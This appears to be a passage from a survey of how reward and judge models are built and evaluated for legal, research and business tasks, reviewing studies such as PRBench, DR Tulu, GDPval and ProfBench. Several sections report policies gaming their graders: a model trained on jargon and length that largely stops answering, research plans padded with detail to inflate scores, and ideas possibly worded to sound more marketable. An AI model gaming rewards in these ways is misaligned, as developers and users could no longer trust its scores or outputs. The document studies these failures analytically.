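Lee and colleagues also took their facts from the whole judgment, because the "Facts" section often leaves out details needed to decide the case. As a result, the model starts with facts the court has already sorted and weighed. But a lawyer advising a client before trial has conflicting accounts, lacks some documents, and doesn't know which account the court will believe.

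### Sentencing, where judges have discretion

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction*, took on the kind of case that LEGIT leaves out. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to predict prison terms in Chinese criminal cases. The policy can search statutes, legal books, precedents and regional sentencing guidelines. It has to list the factors that affect the sentence before it predicts a term, and its reward depends on both:

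reward = 0.8 × (1 if the term falls in the right interval, otherwise 0) + 0.2 × quality of the listed factors

The policy predicts one of ten intervals, ranging from six months or less to more than ten years. A judge model, Qwen3-32B, rates the quality of the policy's factors. A correct interval with factors rated 0.5 receives a reward of 0.9, while a wrong interval with perfectly rated factors receives 0.2.

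In one case, a man in Hunan province defrauded someone of 50,000 yuan. The national statute sets a sentence of three to ten years if the amount is "huge", but doesn't define the term. Under the Hunan guidelines, 50,000 yuan is huge. Because the man had confessed, paid compensation and obtained the victim's forgiveness, the court gave him the minimum of three years. The trained policy found the guideline and predicted the same sentence.

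The factor reward seems to help a little. Chen and colleagues compared policies trained with and without it at five points during training, using 1,698 cases from a separate dataset. The policy with the reward was ahead each time, by 1.1 to 3.9 percentage points, and finished at 38.4% accuracy against 36.2%. All five comparisons come from the same two runs, so they are weaker evidence than five separate experiments would be. In the main results, the full system's accuracy on this dataset is instead 44.3%, so its true accuracy is uncertain.

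Even at 44.3% accuracy, the policy chose the wrong interval in more than half of the cases. Some of these predictions may have been defensible, because another judge could have chosen a different sentence on the same facts. The factor score avoids that problem, because a person can check a factor such as a confession regardless of the sentence the court chose. But the judge model's instructions focus on whether the case facts support each listed factor, so a policy might get a high score for a short list of obvious factors. This risk is similar to the loss of coverage in LEGIT.

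### Judging whether sources support an answer

Some legal questions cannot be answered from the documents provided, and a careful assistant should say so. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to prefer answers that the sources support, and to prefer a refusal when the sources are insufficient.

They started with 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia. For each question, they assembled sets of ten passages. Half of the sets included the passage with the answer, and the others contained only distractors. Four language models answered every question with every set, and another model labelled the answers. When the passages were insufficient, the team ranked refusals above attempts to answer. When the passages were sufficient, the team ranked attempts above refusals, and compared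 attempts by whether the passages supported them, then by correctness, then by completeness. This produced 1,220 pairs, each with a better and a worse answer.

The table shows how often Ministral-8B, a small general model, gave the better answer a higher score on 156 test pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| Legal pairs | 61.9% |
| General pairs about supplied sources | 67.6% |
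| Legal pairs, rewritten to balance length | 81.8% |
| General pairs and rewritten legal pairs | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs hardly helped, and the general pairs helped more even though they contained no law. Franzone and colleagues attribute this to length. Refusals are usually short and complete legal answers usually long, so a judge can learn to go by length instead of what the sources support. Franzone and colleagues therefore rewrote refusals and bad answers to resemble good answers in length and structure. The test pairs may contain refusals rewritten from the same templates, so part of the gain could come from recognising those templates.

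Tests on American law are more informative because the questions came from a different source. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, the model almost always chose "yes". On bar exam questions, accuracy rose only from 56.4% to 60.7%, a gain within the margin of error. The model may have become better at matching an answer to a statute but not much better at deciding between competing legal arguments.

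No lawyer checked the labels on the answers. Labels from three other models usually led to the same preferences, but models often make the same mistakes. The team didn't use the judges to train a policy, so we don't know whether doing so would improve the policy's answers.

Sahoo and Shenk, in *Better Call Reward*, show that training on a poor measure of legal quality can make a model much worse. They rewarded Qwen3-8B for citations, legal jargon and length, then asked it 320 yes-or-no legal questions. The share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90% to 11%, and overall accuracy fell from 50% to 7%. Accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 56% to 66%, but it was then answering only about 35. A developer who looked only at those answers could conclude that the model had become more careful.

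### Questions from legal practice

Most legal work doesn't end in a judgment that a developer can use as an answer key. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Scale AI, instead uses rubrics written by professionals, who also wrote the questions. The legal part has 500 tasks, based on what lawyers ask chatbots or what clients ask lawyers. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, with weights from −10 for a severe error to 10 for something essential.

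An independent expert reviewed each rubric and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria. Experts agreed much less about whether answers met the criteria. On 101 tasks from law and finance, two experts' judgments had a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. The better judge models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

The table below compares this study with the other two that measured agreement between experts. Each study used a different measure, so the numbers can't be ranked directly.

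| Study | What the experts judged | Between experts | Judge models and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Listed issues and the court's conclusions, added up into a score | 0.87 (alpha) | 0.62–0.74 for the stronger models |
| Akyürek and colleagues | Whether an answer meets one criterion | 0.589 (kappa) | 0.535–0.605 |
| Chen and colleagues | Quality of a list of sentencing factors, from 1 to 10 | 0.637 (correlation) | 0.587 for the judge used in training |

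Part of the difference between the first two rows is statistical, because opposite errors on separate issues can cancel out in a total score, while kappa counts every disagreement about a criterion. The court's conclusions also settle questions that PRBench leaves to the expert, such as whether an explanation of a legal risk is adequate. The judge's figure in the last row is slightly inflated because Chen and colleagues compared it with the experts' combined ratings, which contain less noise than one expert's.

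Lee and colleagues used a separate model, rather than lawyers, to grade their trained policy's answers. However, it was the same lenient Gemini model that they had compared with lawyers.

In November 2025, the best model scored 0.50 on PRBench's legal tasks and 0.37 on the 250 hardest. Scores have probably risen since. AnotherWrapper's *Prbench Legal* (2026), a third-party tracker, lists Qwen3.8 Max first with 57.6%, but it collects scores from public evaluations, which may not have used the same grader or settings as Akyürek and colleagues.

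PRBench comes closest to legal advice, but its questions are fixed and the model answers only once, at the end. A lawyer, by contrast, can ask the client for a missing document before giving advice. The other studies cover even narrower tasks, either predicting what a court decided or answering a set question from supplied sources.

Drafting and advocacy are harder to label from court records. A well-drafted contract may prevent a dispute, which leaves no judgment to show that it was good. An advocate has to persuade a particular court while an opponent responds, and the judgment doesn't show whether a different argument would have won. To train a learned judge for this work, developers would need lawyers to compare drafts and briefs, at least until they find a better source of labels.

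## Research and scientific writing

Research rarely gives developers a label as clear as a court's verdict, and the available labels depend on the kind of work. Developers can check a cited claim against its source in minutes, but rerunning an experiment may take days, and they have to carry out a research plan to learn whether it was any good. The closest thing to a label for the writing itself is a good published paper.

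### Planning

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write a plan for a given research goal. One goal was to design a system that automatically improves the documentation language models read when they use software tools. The team took its goals and rubrics from published papers, whose authors had already worked out what such a plan needed:

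1. Llama 4 Maverick read a paper and described up to three insights that were new to it.
2. For each insight, it wrote a goal describing the problem the paper's authors had faced, 15 rubric items and a reference plan.
3. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each rubric to 10 items, scored the candidates and kept the best one from each paper.

Some rubric items repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation, while others cover things the goal doesn't mention, such as how the system decides when to stop revising a document. Experts later rated 84% of the items as at least necessary for a good plan.

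The policy was Qwen3-30B, and a frozen copy of it graded the plans during training. The copy had the rubric and the reference plan, which the policy never saw, so its task was easier than the policy's. For each rubric item, it listed which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violated, for example by being vague or overlooking a flaw. An item counted only if that list was empty:

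reward = share of items satisfied − 1 if the plan exceeds 750 words or breaks the format

A 700-word plan that satisfies six of ten items gets 0.6, and an 800-word plan that satisfies the same six gets −0.4 because it exceeds the length limit. The team added the limit because plans had grown much longer in early experiments.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts then compared plans from before and after training for 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair of plans, with 45 minutes allowed per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained policy's plan 70% of the time, and the average score rose from 7.31 before training to 7.89 after, out of 10.

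| What the experts compared | Trained policy preferred |
|---|---|
| Addresses the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research outcome | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasibility | 36.4% |

Training made the plans more thorough but harder to carry out. Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar trade-off in medical answers, where it was bad enough that their panel preferred the untrained policy. The word limit may be one reason that didn't happen here.

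All three experts agreed on only 33 of the 100 goals, 31 times for the trained policy and twice for the untrained one. If each expert had picked the trained policy's plan with 70% probability, regardless of the goal, we would expect about 34 unanimous verdicts for the trained policy and 3 for the untrained one. The experts therefore shared a general preference for the trained policy but seem to have agreed very little about which particular plans were better. This makes their majority verdict a noisy standard, which may partly explain why a jury of three leading models had a Cohen's kappa of only 0.30 with it.

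### Whether the planning gains held up

The frozen copy's scores rose throughout training, but scores from Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a stronger held-out grader, no longer showed improvement after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the frozen copy's scores. For cost and effort, the frozen copy's scores rose while Claude's fell. The team therefore used the checkpoint from step 100. A company training the strongest available model would have no stronger grader to use and, as the team acknowledges, would need experts for this check.

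At step 100, the gains did hold. The jury (GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) scored the trained policies at least 10% higher, in relative terms, on goals from machine learning, medicine and recent preprints. A policy trained only on medical goals also improved by 15% on machine-learning goals. The team takes this as a sign that the policy learned what makes a plan good in general. It could also have learned what language models score highly, and no experts judged the medical or preprint plans.

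A smaller experiment shows that a rubric score can be a poor measure of research success. Claude graded plans from a 4-billion-parameter policy, which satisfied 12.0% of rubric items before training and 29.7% after. The reference plans, which Llama had summarised from the published papers, satisfied 24.1%. The team blames vague summaries that left out important details, but the small model's untested plans still outscored summaries of completed research that conference reviewers had accepted.

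Both parts of the grading were important. The same policy reached only 20.9% without the goal-specific rubrics and 19.8% without the general guidelines.

### Finding and combining sources

A research assistant that searches the literature can find material that the rubric's writers did not anticipate, so *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) updates the rubric during training. Its 8-billion-parameter model searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations.

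Before training, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric for each question using documents from a web search. At each training step, it reads the policy's latest answers and search results and adds positive and negative criteria. Positive criteria describe strengths or relevant knowledge that the rubric doesn't yet cover. For example, if only one answer finds a recent trial, a new criterion can reward discussing it. Negative criteria describe bad behavior, such as copying retrieved text word for word to make the citations look accurate.

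To limit the list's length, the system drops added criteria on which all the answers score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. It never drops the initial criteria. Rezaei and colleagues also added criteria by comparing answers, but without using retrieved documents.

After learning to imitate 16,000 examples of searching and answering, most of them produced by GPT-5, DR Tulu averaged 53.9 on four benchmarks. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI Deep Research (64.9) and GPT-5 with search (65.8). On one of the benchmarks, DR Tulu cost about $0.002 per question, compared with $1.80 for OpenAI Deep Research. The commercial systems date from 2025. All four benchmarks grade answers with rubrics, as the training did.

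In a shorter experiment, the team compared three kinds of fixed rubric, training only on questions about scientific literature. ScholarQA tests answers to such questions and gives credit for accurate citations.

| Rubric | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| Same general rubric for every question | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
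| Written without a search | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Rubrics written from search results had the best average, but almost all of their gain over the starting model came from ScholarQA. On the other three benchmarks, their main benefit was to avoid most of the decline that the other rubrics caused. In a longer run, letting the rubrics change raised the average by up to two points. The full training run improved all four scores, so the flat results here may be due to the short training and narrow set of questions.

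The method did not need a strong judge. When Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model, wrote the rubrics and graded the answers, the average score after 1,000 training steps was 58.3, compared with 59.6 with GPT models. The team also warns that a higher reward during training did not necessarily mean better benchmark results.

An answer with accurate citations can still be incomplete, and checking those citations won't reveal the studies it left out. Shao and colleagues worked with medical experts to write 47 questions about gene variants that cause rare diseases. The answers may determine whether a patient is eligible for a treatment. DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems on how well its sources supported its claims, but it recovered fewer of the facts that the experts had listed than GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro did.

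### Evidence reviews with published rules

Some methods for assessing evidence have rules strict enough for a program to check much of the work. A systematic review combines the results of studies on a medical question, and its authors first assess each study's risk of bias. They ask, for example, whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Published guidelines list the questions and provide a decision tree that turns the answers into a risk level of low, moderate or high.

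Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Verification*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer these questions in order and then state the risk. A program compares its reasoning with labels for each step:

reward = points for each right question and each right answer + points for the right risk level

Suppose a trial requires four questions, and the model gets 0.5 points for each right question, 0.5 for each right answer and 1 for the right risk level. A fully correct response scores 5 points. A response with the right questions, two wrong answers and the right risk level scores 4. If only the risk level counted, both responses would get the same reward.

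The table gives macro-F1 across the three risk levels. The last two columns come from a separate benchmark, RoBBR.

| Training reward | CochraneForest | RoBBR, Cochrane reviews | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 31.6 | 34.1 | 34.5 |
| Risk level only | 70.2 | 58.0 | 45.1 |
| Risk level and steps | 76.7 | 58.5 | 47.2 |

Most of the improvement came from rewarding the right risk level. Checking the steps added 6.5 points on CochraneForest but only 0.5 and 2.1 on RoBBR. All the training examples came from Cochrane Library reviews, which may explain why both trained models did worst on reviews from elsewhere.

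The program can apply the decision tree perfectly, but despite the term "verifiable", it can't check whether a trial's randomisation was sound. Someone has to read the paper to find that out. Another language model, Llama 3.1 405B, wrote the step labels, and the team then had people verify annotations. If a label was wrong and nobody noticed, the program would penalise the right answer. Pronesti and colleagues prove that training favours correct reasoning on average, but the proof assumes that correct reasoning already earns a higher average reward, which depends on the labels.

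Fixed labels still have a major advantage over a judge model because the policy can't change them with a persuasive wrong answer, but somebody has to label every step beforehand. *FaithMed* (2026) avoids this by scoring each step of medical reasoning against the relevant parts of a rubric, then comparing it with other steps taken when similar evidence was available. This covers reasoning that no decision tree describes, but the policy can again exploit the judge's errors.

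*Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (2026), a benchmark of risk-of-bias assessment, tests whether a model bases its risk level on the right evidence in the study, because a model can guess the correct level by luck.

### Repeating and debugging experiments

A program can rerun an experiment's code and compare the result with the published number. But code can produce the right number without following the paper's method, so a judge also has to compare the code with the method. Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* that language models tend to hallucinate when they compare a paper directly with a code repository. A rubric written for the specific paper gives the judge smaller checks to make. Experts need a lot of time to write one, though, which limits the size of benchmarks such as PaperBench, where models try to reproduce published papers.

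Running the code is most useful when success has a simple measure. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a report from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a research agent build a benchmark of bugs that let a training run finish but make its results worse. A repair succeeds if it restores performance. Before other models were tested, a program ran the agent's own solution to each task and accepted the benchmark only if that solution scored at least 0.9.

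This showed that the tasks could be solved but not that they were worth solving. A model judge reviewed the agent's benchmarks and found faults that the scores alone would not have explained:

- Files that should have contained neutral evidence gave away the answers.
- Some bugs were textbook mistakes that models had probably memorised.
- The agent cited a chapter on causal inference, but the file it had saved was a copy of a university home page.

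Muse Spark 1.1 both built and reviewed the benchmarks, so it may have missed the kinds of fault it tends to introduce. Human direction made a large difference. Claude Opus 5, which had no part in the process, scored 98.0 on a benchmark that the agent designed alone, but 65.9 and 84.4 on two for which people had supplied detailed instructions and source material. These scores are only roughly comparable, because each benchmark had only ten tasks and the agent chose its own subject when it worked alone.

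### Writing a paper

Li and colleagues also tested scientific writing by removing the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from good published papers and asking models to write the missing section at about its original length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the model's version with the original, with each pair presented in both orders. These judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. With rubrics written by GPT-5.6, the model's version scored higher every time.

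The rubrics mostly listed the paper's claims, methods and results. A section could therefore score well by restating the whole paper, while the original section lost points for leaving out details that belonged elsewhere in the paper. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same weakness in medical rubrics.

To correct the grader, Li and colleagues assumed that the published version was better and looked for criteria that would score it higher. One model wrote a rubric for each section from a set of general instructions. Another, Kimi K2.6, revised those instructions using the cases where the scores favoured the model-written version. It was told to look for differences in quality, not superficial signs of who wrote the text. In the first test, the team used eight papers for this process and five others to check the result. Over seven rounds, the average gap on those five went from 4.2 points in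 favour of the model-written version to 2.8 points in favour of the published one. Most of the change came from lower scores for the model-written version.

The new criteria reward staying within the section's purpose and choosing details carefully. There is some evidence that they measure quality and don't just detect human authors. Humans outscored GPT-5.6 by 1.39 points for papers judged well written, but by only 0.37 for those judged poorly written.

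The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the rubrics, wrote new rubrics to target its remaining faults, and trained it again. They wrote a third set of rubrics only for testing. The table gives scores from GPT-5.6, scaled so that the human originals get 10.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
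| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The team ranks writers by their lowest score. The trained model ranks first with 9.6, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 9.4. The two tie on the third set of rubrics, the only set the trained model was not trained on. That comparison may understate the trained model's quality, because the team designed those rubrics to expose its faults.

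All four writers in the table still score higher than the human originals on the second rubrics. These rubrics targeted the faults of the partly trained model, whose score after the first round of training had risen to 11.0 on the first rubrics but fallen to 7.0 on the second. Correcting a grader for one model's habits evidently doesn't make it reliable for grading other writers.

### How small the human check was

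In September 2026, Jason Weston, one of the study's senior authors, claimed on X that the team had "solved the AI slop problem". Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that the claim was based on 38 human judgements.

In 18 of the comparisons, the authors judged sections written for their own papers, without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times. With samples this small, the true preference rates could plausibly be as low as 65% and 75%. The authors also knew which faults the training was supposed to remove, so outside readers might have had a weaker preference.

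Both tests compared the trained model with the same model before training. Neither included the human originals, so they provide no evidence that the trained model writes nearly as well as the experts, or that the judges had been wrong to prefer the models' sections.

Results also varied with the kind of writing. The trained model's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2 for stories but only from 2.7 to 4.0 for Wikipedia articles, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. The team suspects the training judge was too weak for that task.

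The judge's scores also did not reflect a large change in style. The human stories averaged 17 words per sentence, and the untrained model's averaged 13. Training against the rubrics raised the model's average to 27. Adding a reward from a program that measured features such as sentence length lowered it to 20. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without this second reward.

Better prose can make other checks harder. AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) describes research led by Mathijs De Vaan at the University of California, Berkeley. Poor writing tended to go with poor research in papers written by people, but in papers written with language models, polished and complex writing often went with work that was not accepted for publication. As such papers become common, an editor who uses clear prose as a quick sign of careful research would be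 misled more often.

### Whether an idea is true or important

All these judges assess a plan or paper by reading it, without finding out whether its central idea is true. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, shows that this becomes a problem when judging scientific quality and impact. Before seeing any papers written by AI, scientists specified what a good paper on their problem would have to do. Judgements made with the resulting rubrics matched the experts' in all 41 cases on whether a paper had followed the direction set for it. On scientific quality and impact, agreement fell to about 69%, with wide margins of error. One expert complained that a paper told no story, which is hard to turn into a criterion in advance. The benchmark leaves such judgements to experts, though the scientists in the study of Nature-family reviews often disagreed about significance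 too.

Developers can take labels from what happens after a paper is written, such as how often it is cited. A judge trained on these labels can predict which of two papers the research community will value more, then rank new papers before anyone has cited them. Developers can also use its scores to train a policy to propose ideas. But citations measure attention, and a paper can attract more of them because its field is large or because other authors cite it to say that it is wrong. A policy trained this way might learn to propose fashionable topics.

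Peer review provides labels sooner. Li and colleagues' agent built Rebuttal Bench, which uses public exchanges between reviewers and authors to test whether a model can tell if a reply resolves a criticism. Another of the agent's benchmarks, Graveyard Bench, comes closer to testing ideas against reality. A model proposes a research direction, and the benchmark checks whether the scientific record already shows that direction to be a dead end. The record includes medical practices that later trials overturned, clinical trials that didn't support their hypotheses, and psychology findings that other researchers failed to replicate.

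The possible labels therefore stand for quite different things:

| Label | What it records | How it could mislead a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric from a published paper | What the authors' approach required | A sound plan with another approach may lose points |
| Experts' choice between plans | Which plan looks better before anyone tries it | A thorough plan may be impractical |
| Reviewer's response to a reply | Whether the reviewer was satisfied | A persuasive reply may be wrong |
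| Citations | How much attention a paper received | Popular work may be false or unimportant |
| Failed trial or replication | That an idea did not work in one test | A small or badly run test can miss a real effect |

Failed experiments are the only labels in the table that come from testing an idea, but they only show what doesn't work. A model can avoid every known failure by proposing something trivial, or something nobody has tried because it obviously won't work. Training a judge to recognize which new ideas succeed would require results from plans that had been carried out, including some the judge had scored poorly. Without those, the training data would not show which good ideas it had rejected.

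## Managerial and business reasoning

A manager who acts on advice may wait years to learn whether it was good, and even then the result can mislead her. Suppose a consultant advises a retailer to open a second warehouse. Demand has a 70% chance of growing, in which case the warehouse adds $3 million to profit. Otherwise it loses $2 million. The expected gain is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = $1.5 million, so the advice is sound if the estimates are right, but the retailer still has a 30% chance of losing money.

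One outcome is therefore weak evidence about the advice. Suppose half of all recommendations have a 70% chance of success and the other half 30%. A success raises the probability that the recommendation was one of the better ones from 50% to only 70%. Four successes in a row would raise it to 97%, but a retailer opens its second warehouse only once. The result also depends on other people, since a competitor may cut its prices or the staff may run the warehouse badly.

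The retailer also never observes the option it didn't take. This invented example shows why that matters:

| | Change in profit with the warehouse | Change in profit without it | Effect of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer A | +$1 million | +$2 million | −$1 million |
| Retailer B | −$1 million | −$3 million | +$2 million |

If both retailers build, their accounts show only the profits in the first column. A judge trained on those profits would learn to prefer the memo written for A, although building a warehouse hurt A and helped B.

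Outcomes are even harder to use directly in reinforcement learning. GRPO compares perhaps sixteen answers to the same question, but the retailer can act on only one of them, so the other fifteen get no score.

Nobody can rerun the retailer's year without the warehouse to see how it would have gone. Law and research have similar problems, but a court at least rules on the dispute in front of it, and other scientists can often repeat an experiment.

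### Documents, analyses and decisions

Because outcomes are so hard to use, developers usually have experts or models grade the written advice. A high grade could mean several things:

| Target | In the warehouse memo | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| A well-made document | The totals add up and the layout is clear | Read it, with a program checking the arithmetic |
| A sound analysis | The evidence supports the demand forecast, and the memo considers renting space instead | Have an expert examine the data and assumptions |
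| A decision that turns out well | The retailer earns more than it would have without the warehouse | Wait, then estimate what would have happened otherwise |

A polished memo can rest on a forecast that nobody checked, and a profit or loss may not show whether the analysis behind it was sound. If a judge is trained on how memos look to a reader, its scores may be accurate for the first row but give the retailer little information about the last.

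### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI built *GDPval* from tasks that professionals in 44 occupations had done in their own jobs. These professionals had an average of 14 years' experience, and the 220 tasks in the public set took a mean of 404 minutes each. Other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled deliverables from a person and from models, with the request and reference files in front of them.

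Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the models tested, all from 2025 or earlier. The experts rated its work as good as the human's or better in 47.6% of comparisons. The comparisons weren't perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

The experts compared whole deliverables, so their choices combine the first two rows of the table. They liked Claude's work particularly for its formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5's for its accuracy, yet Claude had the higher overall win rate. This doesn't prove that layout outweighed accuracy, because Claude did best on slides, spreadsheets and PDFs, while GPT-5 did best on plain text.

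Presentation clearly had some effect, though. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them for layout errors, and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts. The experts' preference for the model's work rose by 5 percentage points.

The tasks also leave out much of what managers do. They come with the relevant files and clear instructions, and exclude work that depends on talking to colleagues or on extensive unwritten knowledge. When OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, omitting details such as where to find the data and how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. A manager often has to decide what the problem is before anyone can write a prompt with those details.

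### What 66% agreement means

Because expert comparisons are so slow, OpenAI also trained an automated grader based on GPT-5. To measure its accuracy, the team recorded each verdict as 1 for the model's deliverable, 0 for the human's and 0.5 for a tie:

agreement = average of (1 − |expert's verdict − grader's verdict|)

If the expert prefers the model's work and the grader's output is a tie, that comparison counts as 0.5. By this measure, agreement was 65.7% between the grader and experts, and 70.8% among experts.

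The gap looks small partly because random choices would agree 50% of the time. Suppose one deliverable is always truly better, there are no ties, and everyone's errors are independent. Experts who agree 70.8% of the time would then each pick the worse deliverable about 18% of the time, and the grader would pick it about 26% of the time.

The percentage also depends on which models are compared. *GDPval* lists win rates against the human deliverable for four OpenAI models, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. A rule that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts about 71% of the time across these four models, ignoring ties, but would do much worse on Claude Opus 4.1.

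The grader can't handle some tasks at all. OpenAI excluded 12 of the 220 because the grader has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts and has trouble with sounds other than speech. These are practical limits that better software could remove. Other weaknesses matter more for training:

- **It has to separate similar answers.** The agreement figures come from comparisons between a model and a person. In training, the grader would have to rank several answers from the same policy, which probably differ less.
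- **It is less reliable on strong OpenAI models.** Its agreement with experts was lower for their work, which OpenAI links to the tendency of models to favour their own answers. A policy that learned to write like GPT-5 might therefore get a higher score without doing better work.
- **Its mistakes repeat.** If one expert in three is taken in by a confident sales forecast, a panel can outvote her. If the grader is taken in every time, training reinforces such forecasts every time.

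Agreement also doesn't measure how bad an answer is. OpenAI had other experts re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to the human's. They rated about 3% of it catastrophic, a category that includes recommending fraud. Their most common rating was acceptable but weaker. Both kinds of loss count as 0 in the formula. Since GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, catastrophic work made up roughly 2% of the total. A grader that misjudged all of it would lose only about two points of agreement, even though following the advice could do a company serious harm.

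OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### Consulting and finance rubrics

With a rubric, a judge can focus on the analysis rather than the layout. The rubrics in PRBench, by Akyürek and colleagues, cover finance as well as law. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks, split equally between physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each is a request that a professional might give a junior colleague, and the answer is a report of several pages. In one finance task, an investment bank is considering a new unit for health and environmental projects. The model has to explain how an international vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and suggest three to five organisations or causes that could raise money the same way.

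The 38 people who wrote the tasks also wrote the criteria and graded the answers, without using language models. About 18% had an MBA and 45% a PhD, and the others had related degrees and work experience. They spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and wrote 15 to 60 weighted criteria for it. Reviewers asked for improvements to 41% of the criteria.

Of the criteria, 63% concern reasoning, 34% concern finding the right information, and only 3% concern style. But a criterion labelled as reasoning can simply require the memo to include a fact. For example, one criterion for the vaccine task is that the memo "states that vaccines are one of the most successful and cost-effective health investments". A memo can meet this criterion and still recommend an organisation that would be unable to sell its bonds.

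Experts agreed closely on whether answers met the criteria (Fleiss' kappa of 0.91), possibly because criteria like this one name a specific statement to look for.

Models were less accurate. The judge that Wang and colleagues chose, GPT-OSS-120B, had a macro-F1 of 79.7 for consulting and 72.2 for finance, compared with 89.5 for physics. They also measured whether each judge favoured particular models:

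bias towards a model = share of criteria the judge credits − share the experts credit

bias index = largest bias − smallest bias

GPT-4.1 overrated o3 by 5.5 points, Grok 4 by 5.0 and DeepSeek-R1 by 4.6. Its bias index was only 0.9 because it overrated all three by similar amounts. The chosen judge had an index of 0.5, and its overall score for each model was within 1.3 points of the experts' score.

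That precision comes from averaging over many criteria, where wrongly credited and wrongly rejected ones cancel out, but they cancel less well within a single memo. If a judge gets one criterion in five wrong, erring equally often in each direction, its score for a memo with 30 criteria will typically be off by about 8 points. The same judge can therefore rank models well and still be unreliable at picking the best of sixteen memos.

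The table gives scores for some of the models tested in 2025:

| Model | Finance | Consulting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 63.7 | 80.0 |
| o3 | 60.9 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0 | 74.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.5 | 69.4 |

Longer reports scored higher in finance but not in consulting. When the team changed GPT-5's verbosity setting from low to high, its finance score rose from 60.7 to 65.6, while its consulting score stayed at 78.7.

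### Training on judged business ideas

Choi, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *MBA*, trained a model to propose business ideas. They started with 2,000 images, such as crowded streets, app screens and circuit boards, and asked three questions about each, on cost, technology and user experience. GPT-4o searched the web for market evidence and wrote five reference ideas per question, 30,000 in total. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model first learned to imitate these ideas and then trained with GRPO on two rewards:

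- **Creativity.** A 72-billion-parameter model ranked four new ideas by how much they differed from the reference ideas.
- **Feasibility.** A program measured how closely an idea resembled entries in a library of apps, scientific papers and other web sources. A language model then split the idea into factual claims, and the system checked them against Wikipedia.

This version gave creativity a weight of 0.7 and feasibility 0.3. Another version also trained on the six criteria used in the final test. A different model, with 78 billion parameters, graded the ideas for 100 new images. The table shows four of the six criteria:

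| Model | Innovativeness (1–5) | Competitive advantage (1–4) | Market size (0–3) | Technical validity (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 3.15 | 2.62 | 1.94 | 3.06 |
| Trained on creativity and feasibility | 3.98 | 3.19 | 2.20 | 3.12 |
| Trained on the test criteria as well | 4.00 | 3.32 | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| GPT-5 | 3.97 | 3.27 | 2.10 | 3.08 |

Choi and colleagues report gains of 25.6% and 35.8% over multimodal baselines. The relative gains over the untrained model in the table are smaller, averaging about 11% and 22% across the six criteria. All the results come from a single run.

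The first version's gains are more interesting because it never trained on the test criteria. But it gained most in innovativeness, and rewarding difference from the reference ideas is close to rewarding innovativeness. The second version gained most in market size, where it far outscored GPT-5, while its technical validity fell slightly. No customers took part in the test. The policy may have found ideas with larger markets or learned to describe its ideas in ways that make the market sound larger.

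The feasibility reward has a similar weakness. An idea can resemble existing apps because people want such products, or because the market is already full. The team acknowledges that an idea may suit one entrepreneur but be unrealistic for another with less capital or expertise.

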